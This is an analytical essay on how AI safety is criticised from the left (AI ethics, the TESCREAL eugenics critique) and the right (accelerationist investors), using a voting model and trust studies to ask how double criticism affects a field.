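# AI safety under criticism from the left and the right, and what happened to earlier fields in that position

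## AI safety, its two sets of critics, and how double criticism could work

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Computer scientists, philosophers, campaigners and employees of AI companies work in it. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The field developed over about thirty years, mainly outside universities, and became widely known only in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

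As AI safety gained public attention, it drew critics from the left and the right. Critics on the left call it an ideology with roots in eugenics and say it distracts from the harms AI does now. Critics on the right call it censorship and a partisan project. The two groups share few premises and want different things done. People in a field criticized from both sides may be reassured, thinking this puts them near the middle. They may also find that they have no allies when a budget or a law comes to a vote. Specialists in nuclear arms control, family planning and solar geoengineering, as well as advisers to the US Congress, have also faced critics from opposing sides, with differing results.

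### How AI safety and AI ethics became separate communities

The first people to worry about losing control of AI had started out as enthusiasts for it. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists who hoped to overcome the biological limits of human life. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted smarter-than-human machines as soon as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make one benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. LessWrong, a website that grew out of his blog, became the place to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can,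 before the mainstream took the idea seriously.

The money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of resources. It began among philosophers in Oxford, and its members at first gave mainly to people in extreme poverty. Many of its leaders later accepted longtermism. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. If a trillion people could live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation.

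Open Philanthropy, the richest institution in the movement, was slow to apply this reasoning to AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI an official grant area, and it has since spent more than $530 million on it, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving. It also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.

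*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed members of the AI safety community on forums, forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. They described close ties, a shared jargon and an influence on policy out of proportion to the group's size, and saw a danger of intellectual monoculture.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. It took shape in the mid-2010s, after researchers had found racial bias in face recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. It drew on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. It soon had its own conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and institutions such as the AI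 Now Institute. Its ideas shaped the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House released in 2022.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities can interpret the same failure differently. If a system that ranks job applicants marks women down, someone trained in AI safety will probably see a badly specified objective, because the system learned to imitate past hiring decisions when its designers wanted good ones. Someone trained in AI ethics will ask who chose the data, who profits, how a rejected applicant can appeal and whether the firm should use such a system at all.

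Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two groups work. They started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. Only 9.5% of the papers mixed the two vocabularies. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations inside one community rose to 90.7%. But about half of the authors in that network had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their work. A single keyword is enough to put an author in that group,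 so the figure overstates how many people work in both fields, but the separation is less complete than the 83.1% suggests.

People disagree about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that, on the plainest definition, it covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. People in the field tend to use the term more narrowly, either for work on catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide meaning, arguing that the borders of a discipline affect who collaborates with whom and which researchers politicians listen to. By 2024 companies and politicians had stretched the term further. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", a goal that everyone endorses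 and defines to suit themselves. Most critics on either side have the narrow meaning in mind.

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm that the industry was already doing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) reviewed each camp's complaints about the other and traced many of their disagreements to one about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. People in AI safety generally think that developers will eventually be able to build a system that could do so, while people in AI ethics generally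 put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The camps also disagree about whether to put first the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, or those of the people who now carry most of the burden. Yet both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

### The critics, and how loosely "left" and "right" fit them

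The best-known critics on the left come from AI ethics. Timnit Gebru studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020, in circumstances that are much disputed. With the philosopher Émile Torres she coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI and descend in part from eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up their account and adds the complaint that the leading AI companies wrote their safety frameworks undemocratically, working internally without consulting the communities they affect. Other leading figures in AI ethics include Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. Some in the field make the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

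The most powerful critics on the right have been technology investors allied with Donald Trump, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Some of their arguments go back to effective accelerationism, an online movement of 2022 whose followers wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, without regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, or scaring officials into writing rules that suit the company. Albergotti (2025) reported the attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Still, there are real ties behind the suspicion. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they distrusted OpenAI on safety. Moskovitz was a major early investor, and Karnofsky,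 the husband of one of the founders, joined the staff in 2025. Other critics on the right call AI safety censorship, a means of controlling what people or AI systems may say.

Neither label fits its group closely. Effective accelerationism began as a subculture on social media with no party behind it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither camp. They regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity and reject talk of imminent superintelligence. Both parties also include people who worry about AI. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene distrust the AI companies and fear for jobs, children and religious life. On this subject they have more in common with the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren than with Sacks.

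*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. In reporting on the safety and failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak capabilities and easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. It therefore helps to call an argument left-coded or right-coded when audiences associate it with one political side, regardless of who makes it. The distraction claim, for example, is left-coded even when a libertarian makes it.

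### A hundred votes and three options

The effect opposed critics can have on a field depends on what they would accept. For example, suppose a legislature of 100 members must decide whether to keep an agency as it is (S, for status quo), abolish it (A) or replace it with a different body (R).

| Members | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | A | S | R |
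| Left | 35 | R | S | A |
| Centre | 25 | S | A or R | A or R |

Seventy-five members want a change, but the agency survives because they want incompatible changes and neither has enough support. In a vote between keeping and abolishing the agency, the left joins the centre and keeping it wins by 60 to 40. In a vote between keeping and replacing it, the right joins the centre and keeping it wins by 65 to 35. This protection lasts only while each set of critics prefers the agency to the other's remedy. It also requires a voting rule under which a proposal must beat the status quo head to head, as a bill must in most parliaments. If each member voted for one favourite and the largest group won, abolition would pass with 40 votes.

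Suppose the left still wants a replacement most but now thinks that no agency at all would be better than this one, so it ranks the options R, A, S. Abolition then beats keeping the agency by 75 to 25, though the right hasn't changed its position and the left need not have accepted any of the right's reasons. The critics now form a joint majority, in which people who oppose each other can together defeat a field because each side prefers the other's remedy to leaving things as they are.

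In this version, only the left prefers the other side's remedy to the status quo, so the majority against the agency is fragile. Suppose the centre prefers a replacement to nothing. Once the agency is gone, a motion to set up the replacement passes by 60 to 40, and the right gets the outcome it likes least. Members on the right who foresee this will vote to keep the agency, and it survives by 65 to 35. If the right also preferred replacement to the status quo, its members would not have this reason to keep the agency, and it would lose by 75 to 25 against either alternative. The main question about any field with opposed critics is therefore whether each set prefers the other's remedy to the status quo.

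The agency can also be abolished without any change to the rankings in the table. Suppose that the left prefers keeping the agency to abolishing it, but has criticised it for so long that its members do not turn up to vote. Abolition then wins by 40 to 25. At least 15 of the left's 35 members would have to vote for the agency to prevent this, since a tie at 40 leaves it in place. A field in this situation has a missing defender, because the party that would normally defend it against the other party's attacks no longer does so. The danger is greatest where survival needs active support, as with a budget that lapses unless legislators renew it, and where the usual defenders have complaints that make a defence awkward. The defender need not be a political party. The budget scholar Philip Joyce, writing on Econbrowser (2025), regretted that the budget committees of Congress, which had generally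 defended the Congressional Budget Office against criticism from the executive branch, were giving it little support.

A US Senate vote in July 2025 was a rough test of these ideas. Sacks and his allies wanted Congress to pass a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Bannon, Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul campaigned against it, as did Sanders and Warren, and the Senate rejected it by 99 to 1. Justen calls this a "horseshoe coalition". Its members only had to prefer leaving states free to legislate, and did not have to agree on what AI law should contain, so the episode is weak evidence that left and right could agree on a remedy against AI safety. If anything, it suggests that on regulation the left ranks the investors' remedy last. Critics' opposed demands also protect a field only from decisions that require winning a vote. Trump did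 not need one in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

### Radicals on one's own side

A field's standing depends on its allies as well as its critics. In what is called the radical flank effect, more radical actors can improve or damage the standing of moderates. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". Someone who read both might have concluded that six months was a modest request, or that the letter's signatories really wanted a shutdown.

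Which reading prevails probably depends on whether the audience can tell the moderates from the radicals, and on whether the moderates have something separate to offer, such as a bill that the radicals reject. In AI safety, the two groups are hard to tell apart because they have shared websites, vocabulary and history. The field is better placed to offer something separate because its members disagree openly, for instance over whether Anthropic is a cautious company that may prevent a disaster or a hypocritical one that is hastening it.

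Critics also have flanks. Someone who wants to abolish an agency can make a colleague who wants to halve its budget look reasonable. In the example of the hundred votes, the 25 members of the centre are the ones a flank could sway. If they decided that the agency's defenders were all extremists and did not vote, the right would win the vote to abolish the agency by 40 to 35.

### Does criticism from both sides earn trust?

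Credit for neutrality is the trust an institution gains when onlookers take criticism from both sides as a sign of fairness. It requires onlookers to hear both sets of complaints and to treat them as evidence about the institution rather than about the people complaining.

The classic experiment bears on the second condition. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Sixty-eight students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7. The two groups also remembered the content differently.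 Pro-Israeli students recalled 16% of the references to Israel as favourable and 57% as unfavourable, while pro-Arab students recalled 42% as favourable and 26% as unfavourable.

People with strong feelings can therefore easily make opposite complaints about the same broadcast. (Vallone and colleagues found no such general tendency in earlier pilot studies of mild supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election.) Complaints from both sides do not show that the broadcast was fair. The neutral students rated it 3.8, on the same side of the midpoint as the pro-Israeli students and much closer to them than to the pro-Arab students. Anyone who concluded that the networks were balanced because both sides were angry would have disagreed with the neutral students.

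The idea that complaints from both sides earn a broadcaster credit for neutrality assumes that people trust it more once they learn of those complaints. Vallone and colleagues did not test this assumption. Later experiments come closer by varying who attacks a group of experts or who approves of it.

The most relevant of them concerns the pandemic. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) describes a series of survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Some participants read that Democratic governors had questioned the accuracy of models of the epidemic, and others read the same about Republican governors. The Democratic criticism lowered support for science. The Republican criticism had little negative effect, and among Democrats it raised support for science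 and for using the models. A real quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, playing down the models cut support for using them by 13%. Kriner's explanation is that people discount Republican criticism of such science because they expect it, whereas they don't expect it from Democrats.

If this carries over to other fields, criticisms from the two sides do not cancel out. The expected critic does little damage and may even rally the other party, while the unexpected one does most of the harm. Here too the field suffers from lacking a defender, this time through a loss of public trust. The effect on AI safety would depend heavily on which side the public expects to be hostile. If people assume that the right dislikes regulation and the left favours it, left-wing criticism is more damaging. But Kreps and Kriner studied one topic in one unusual spring, and voters' expectations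 about AI are much less settled than their expectations about epidemiology and the parties were in 2020.

Attacks seem to have less effect when no familiar party is behind them. For *How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions of Journalists*, Egelhofer (2023) showed 548 Austrians the Twitter page of a fictional politician who was sharing news of two scientific findings. One group also saw the politician accuse scientists of lying, another saw the same accusation against journalists, and a third saw no accusation. The effects were small overall. Only people with strong anti-elitist attitudes believed the findings less, and they also found the attacking politician more trustworthy and authentic. This subgroup result is tentative, because Egelhofer had planned for 750 participants and lost many to failed attention checks. In *The effects of witnessing harassment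 of scientists on public perceptions of science*, an experiment with 1,246 participants, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder found that reading abuse of scientists by members of the public reduced trust in the scientists under attack, but not in scientists generally or in scientific information. On this evidence, a field can keep the public's trust through a good deal of abuse of its best-known members, provided the public sees the field as larger than those members, which is less likely for a small field with a few famous names.

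Siding with one party does not look like a good response to criticism from both. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that when experimenters later told Americans about the endorsement, trust in US scientists fell among Trump's supporters and did not rise significantly among Biden's. An institution that sides with one party for protection may thus lose the other party's trust and gain little in return, at least from the public.

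A study of the US central bank raises a more basic problem for the idea that an institution can earn credit for neutrality by displeasing both sides. Kuang (2025) surveyed American households about the Federal Reserve on the day of Trump's second inauguration. People who thought the bank leaned towards their own politics trusted it more and rated it as more independent. If the same holds for other institutions, one that neither side regards as its own would start at a disadvantage with both. Explaining the bank's goals and how it works reduced the partisan differences in how people saw it.

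Not everyone in AI safety accepts that partisanship does so much harm. In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that a partisan who embraces a popular policy benefits without hurting the policy. One example is Sanders's opposition to Flock surveillance cameras, which many right-wing commentators applauded while insulting him. A few chosen anecdotes cannot overturn the results of experiments with thousands of participants, but they concern a different outcome. The experiments mostly measured trust in experts and institutions, while garrison is writing about support for a policy, and voters may support a proposal from people they distrust.

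## The TESCREAL critique of AI safety

The claim that AI safety descends from eugenics comes mainly from *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper Gebru and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism, sexism and ableism, therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They add that the builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability, and they urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks instead of AGI.

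At a 2023 event that the magazine Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres described leaving longtermism after years as a believer. Torres's reasons included its weak philosophical arguments and the history of utopian movements that turned violent because they thought their ends justified any means. Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics from the start, and said she was surprised by how direct the link was.

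The paper makes claims about where ideas came from, what people now believe, and what those people's work does, and each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Mailing list archives from 1996 are good evidence of what the list's members wrote then, but poor evidence of what a safety researcher hired last year thinks about heredity.

### The seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym as a single name for the whole set of ideologies because they kept having to explain that Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist and a former Extropian who expected the singularity and helped to found longtermism. The table draws on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a companion to the paper with references to its sections.

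| Ideology | Central idea | Evidence offered for a link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits and become "posthuman". | The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, through technology and free markets. | In 1996 leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. |
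| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people and change becomes too fast to understand. | In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the supposed danger of less intelligent people having more children, as an existential risk. |
| Cosmism | People should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel, who wrote its modern manifesto, wanted to create "transhuman AGI". |
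| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this above all to AI. | Leading figures attach great weight to IQ and have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ. |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people could live in it. | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". |

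The evidence on cosmism and longtermism has nothing to do with heredity. Bostrom's remark shows how small a massacre can look to someone who compares it with trillions of future lives. That is a serious objection to longtermism, but it does not depend on any link to eugenics.

### What the history proves

Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. In the first, reformers and governments tried to control who had children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for improving the human "stock". From 1909 until 1979, California sterilised people it judged unfit. The second wave, often called "liberal eugenics", began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people directly. Supporters of this wave left the choice to individuals. Torres counts transhumanism as part of it.

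The historical claim is accurate for transhumanism. Huxley openly supported eugenics, although Globaia is wrong that he developed transhumanism while president of the Eugenics Society, since his essay came out two years before he took office. The word "eugenics" is more problematic. Most people condemn eugenics because of what governments did to people against their will, whereas a patient who pays for a life-extending treatment coerces no one. Torres replies that a liberal eugenics programme would restrict freedom in practice. This may be right, since parents whose neighbours all enhance their children are not entirely free to refuse. But this prediction is about enhancement and has little bearing on people trying to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

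Besides eugenics, the movement has roots in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, according to the summary of *TESCREAL*, a later chapter by Torres. The summary dates the movement itself to the early 1990s.

Rejecting an idea because of its origins is the genetic fallacy. Galton also devised statistical regression, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both committed eugenicists, built much of modern statistics. Researchers in AI ethics use those methods to show that face recognition fails more often on dark-skinned women, and the methods' history doesn't make the results less valid. An idea's origins can still be a good reason to examine it more closely, for example if people in AI safety adopted without scrutiny the assumption that a single quantity called intelligence ranks both people and machines. But Gebru and Torres make the stronger claim that the old prejudices are widespread today because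 of this ancestry, and that claim needs evidence about the present.

### Who belongs to the bundle

Their evidence on people and money is stronger. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, approached Thiel for money after the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two existential-risk organisations, was another early backer of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within its first year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

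Some of these links are weaker than they appear. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. The general finding is still sound. People who feared AGI helped fund the companies now racing to build it, which is awkward for AI safety. This criticism is about what the movement has done, and it would be just as damaging if the movement had no connection to Galton's eugenics.

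It is harder to say who counts as a TESCREAList. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later uses the word for anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Under the looser definition, a LessWrong reader who gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity is a TESCREAList, regardless of her views on posthumans or space.

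Many effective altruists accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. *Against Contractionism*, a reply in Mindplex Magazine, compares the label to the stereotype that Scots are mean with money. Gebru and Torres have conceded part of this. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that the later letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism, apart perhaps from longtermism. Globaia notes that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

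The evidence about present attitudes consists mostly of examples. Torres found an old email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom claimed, in crude terms, that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Torres has described the first article in the Truthdig series as a catalogue of some of the more egregious views in the community. Such examples show that the attitudes exist, including among leaders, who matter because they choose whom to hire and fund. Establishing whether the attitudes are widespread would require asking a sample of AI safety researchers and a comparable group of scientists the same questions about race, disability and heredity.

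The scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism is more telling than any email because an institution tried it out. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that candidates could earn points for IQ only if theirs was above 120, and that a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points. She also reported that people working on AI scored high, while those working on poverty or climate change scored low. Somebody at the Centre evidently thought IQ was a fair measure of a person's use to the world. Eugenicists thought so too, though nothing in Cremer's account concerns who should have children.

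Some critics have gone further than the paper, and Bristow and colleagues recorded their claim that all concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is fundamentally rooted in eugenics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a counterexample by Gebru's own account. She said that Bengio, whom she knew, had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle and had shown no interest in existential risk until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She attributed the change to something like religious conversion. It is equally possible that Tegmark had a good argument, and the only way to find out is to assess it.

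### Doomers and accelerationists

Critics of the paper most often reply that the bundle joins people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of advanced AI, while Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing it will cause deaths. Torres answers that the two share a vision in which people or their digital descendants live indefinitely and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, repeats this answer on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quoting Torres as calling the two visions "more or less identical". Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a time.

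Brennan grants much of this. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on elections and free speech. Similarly, an outsider to Silicon Valley may notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. The label therefore has some use for outsiders, but it is a poor guide to politics, because someone who knows only that both men are TESCREALists cannot tell which would vote for a ban.

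Extending the TESCREAL label to accelerationists can also misrepresent their arguments. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents Andreessen's case for developing AI quickly as a longtermist obligation. But the deaths he says AI could prevent are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. The victims would be people alive now or soon, so an argument about these deaths doesn't depend on any premise about the distant future.

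Some people who want to slow down still fit Torres's description. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies would still head for superintelligence but take perhaps a decade over a transition that might otherwise take a year. Others oppose building it at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead. Aguirre helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which Globaia lists among the longtermist organisations. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues against building it. It is therefore false that everyone in the bundle wants AGI in the end, though many of the most powerful people in it do.

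### Fear of extinction without longtermism

Torres's case against longtermism starts from Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital. Compared with that number, the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty hardly count. But an argument for worrying about AI can leave out future people. Gebru and Torres cite leading figures who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20% or more. If the chance were 16% and every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected death toll among the 8 billion people now alive would be about 1.3 billion, the same as Torres's figure for people in severe poverty.

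Brennan thinks the real dispute is whether anyone should believe the 16% figure. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, Brennan writes, and people who don't expect it worry more about the climate, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because the philosophy matters a great deal when the odds are low. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected toll among people alive today would be 8,000 deaths, and few governments would make it their first priority. If the sum included 10^58 future people, the risk would still outweigh everything else. The philosophy hardly matters when the odds are high, as most people who have built careers on AI risk think they are.

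Torres also objects to how existential risk is defined. Bostrom first defined it in terms of a transhumanist future, so the term covers the loss of a utopia as well as everyone's death. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, published in Truthdig, Torres asks why anyone who rejects the utopia should care about losing it. The objection succeeds against Bostrom's definition but doesn't address the simpler fear that everyone will die. Torres, who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, says that caring about future generations is quite different from longtermism.

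Some leading figures do reason the way Torres fears. In his *Time* article calling for a shutdown, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan replies that nuclear powers have weighed such risks since 1945, for example when arming Ukraine, and that Torres's own preferred moratorium on AI would also require the threat of force. This is a fair defence of the proposed air strikes, but it does not justify the remark about the stars, which gives the distant future great weight.

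### The language of safety

Gebru and Torres say that builders of AGI use the language of safety first to attract resources for the project and then to direct scrutiny towards a hypothetical apocalypse. Their paper is a history of ideas, so it cannot settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. That would require evidence from newspapers and laws. On accountability, Gebru and Torres offer a set of cases. OpenAI, which promises to benefit all of humanity, relied on Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, and who said the work left them "mentally scarred". At the Truthdig event, Gebru added that OpenAI had asked the US Congress for regulation and then, when the European Union produced some, said it might have to leave Europe.

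These cases show that a company can talk about saving humanity while it treats people badly. To show that the talk helps companies do this, one would need evidence that officials or journalists were more lenient towards those that used it. Two of the paper's other cases suggest that the talk is not needed. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise research and solve mathematical problems, and withdrew it after three days in which users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was well known for ridiculing fears of extinction. LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images that turned out to include child sexual abuse material, came from a small German non-profit. Torres also accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google, and the profit motive would explain low pay for data workers.

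Other critics argue for accountability without tracing AI safety to eugenics. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of transformative AI as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to "longtermist abstractions" but take both long-term and current risks seriously. AI safety researchers who want companies to answer for what they build could accept most of this. They would find it hard to accept being called heirs of eugenics, and may stop reading a critique that does so before they reach the arguments they agree with.

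### Narrow systems

The paper ends with an engineering argument that does not depend on its historical claims. A system that identifies a crop disease has a defined job, so engineers can specify what counts as success, test for it and set limits on use. AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while other advocates define it as matching an educated person's cognitive abilities or learning to act in any environment. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can test a machine meant to do everything the way engineers test a bridge or a drug.

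Many people in AI safety would agree, because they fear that developers cannot specify what they want from a very capable system. The objection to the proposal is that a system with a defined task can still do harm. The face recognition and criminal sentencing software that gave rise to AI ethics was narrow. Because it was narrow, engineers could test it, and they did. But the firms and courts that used it had not always asked the right questions, so someone still has to insist that narrow systems are tested.

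Giving up general systems would also have drawbacks, and the paper's evidence on this is dated. It cites Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. The company's chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although researchers had found that the large models did badly in those languages. That was in 2023, and the models' performance in these languages needs retesting with every new generation.

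### How the label spread, and what the right did with it

The label was in use before the paper came out. In June 2023, Torres reported that the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had used or investigated it. In April 2024, the month the paper came out, the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Eugenics on steroids" on the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Academics in distant fields also used the material. *What We Do Not Know* (2025), on the use of chatbots in business, cites the *Guardian* article and two by Torres. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

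The target of the TESCREAL critique shifted from the movement to build AGI, the subject of the original paper's abstract, to the AI safety movement. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, attributes to Gebru and Torres an argument about the roots of the AI safety movement, and adds that the humanity this movement promises to liberate excludes Black people. Torres had made the shift easier in 2023 by writing that longtermists pioneered AI safety. Still, a criticism of people who build AGI does not automatically apply to people who want to stop them.

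Gebru now reaches a larger public. She won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026) and has announced a memoir and manifesto, *Deep Unlearning*. Duran (2026) introduced her that November on a podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, about whether the story of a godlike machine is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. Journalists still write about eugenics, but not always in connection with AI safety. *A hotbed of eugenics* (Cockerell, 2026) traces it from Stanford University's past to present attempts in Silicon Valley to breed "super babies".

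The right has shown less interest in the acronym because its main targets include Thiel, Musk and Andreessen, all allies of Donald Trump at one time or another. An early article in the *Washington Spectator* used it to explain "Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn". Critics on the right more often attack individual ideologies within TESCREAL. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) attacks transhumanism as a war on humanity. Effective altruism also attracts moral criticism that religious conservatives can share. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris credits both Torres and the investor Nic Carter with shaping his view of Bankman-Fried. Carter condemns effective altruism for using people as instruments, which he says violates both Kant's ethics and Christian teaching.

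Gebru and Torres agree with Andreessen about effective altruism but not about what should happen next. A reader on the left who accepts Gebru and Torres's account has little reason to defend AI safety against Andreessen, since that account places both in the TESCREAL bundle. The reader also has no reason to help Andreessen, because Gebru and Torres want AGI abandoned, which is the outcome he would like least.

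## The claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention, money or regulation away from people whom AI is harming now. It does not depend on any theory about eugenics, and someone who thinks the founders of AI safety had impeccable motives can still believe it. The claim spread in 2023, and critics were still repeating it in autumn 2026. Solar geoengineering researchers face a similar worry that their work weakens efforts to cut emissions.

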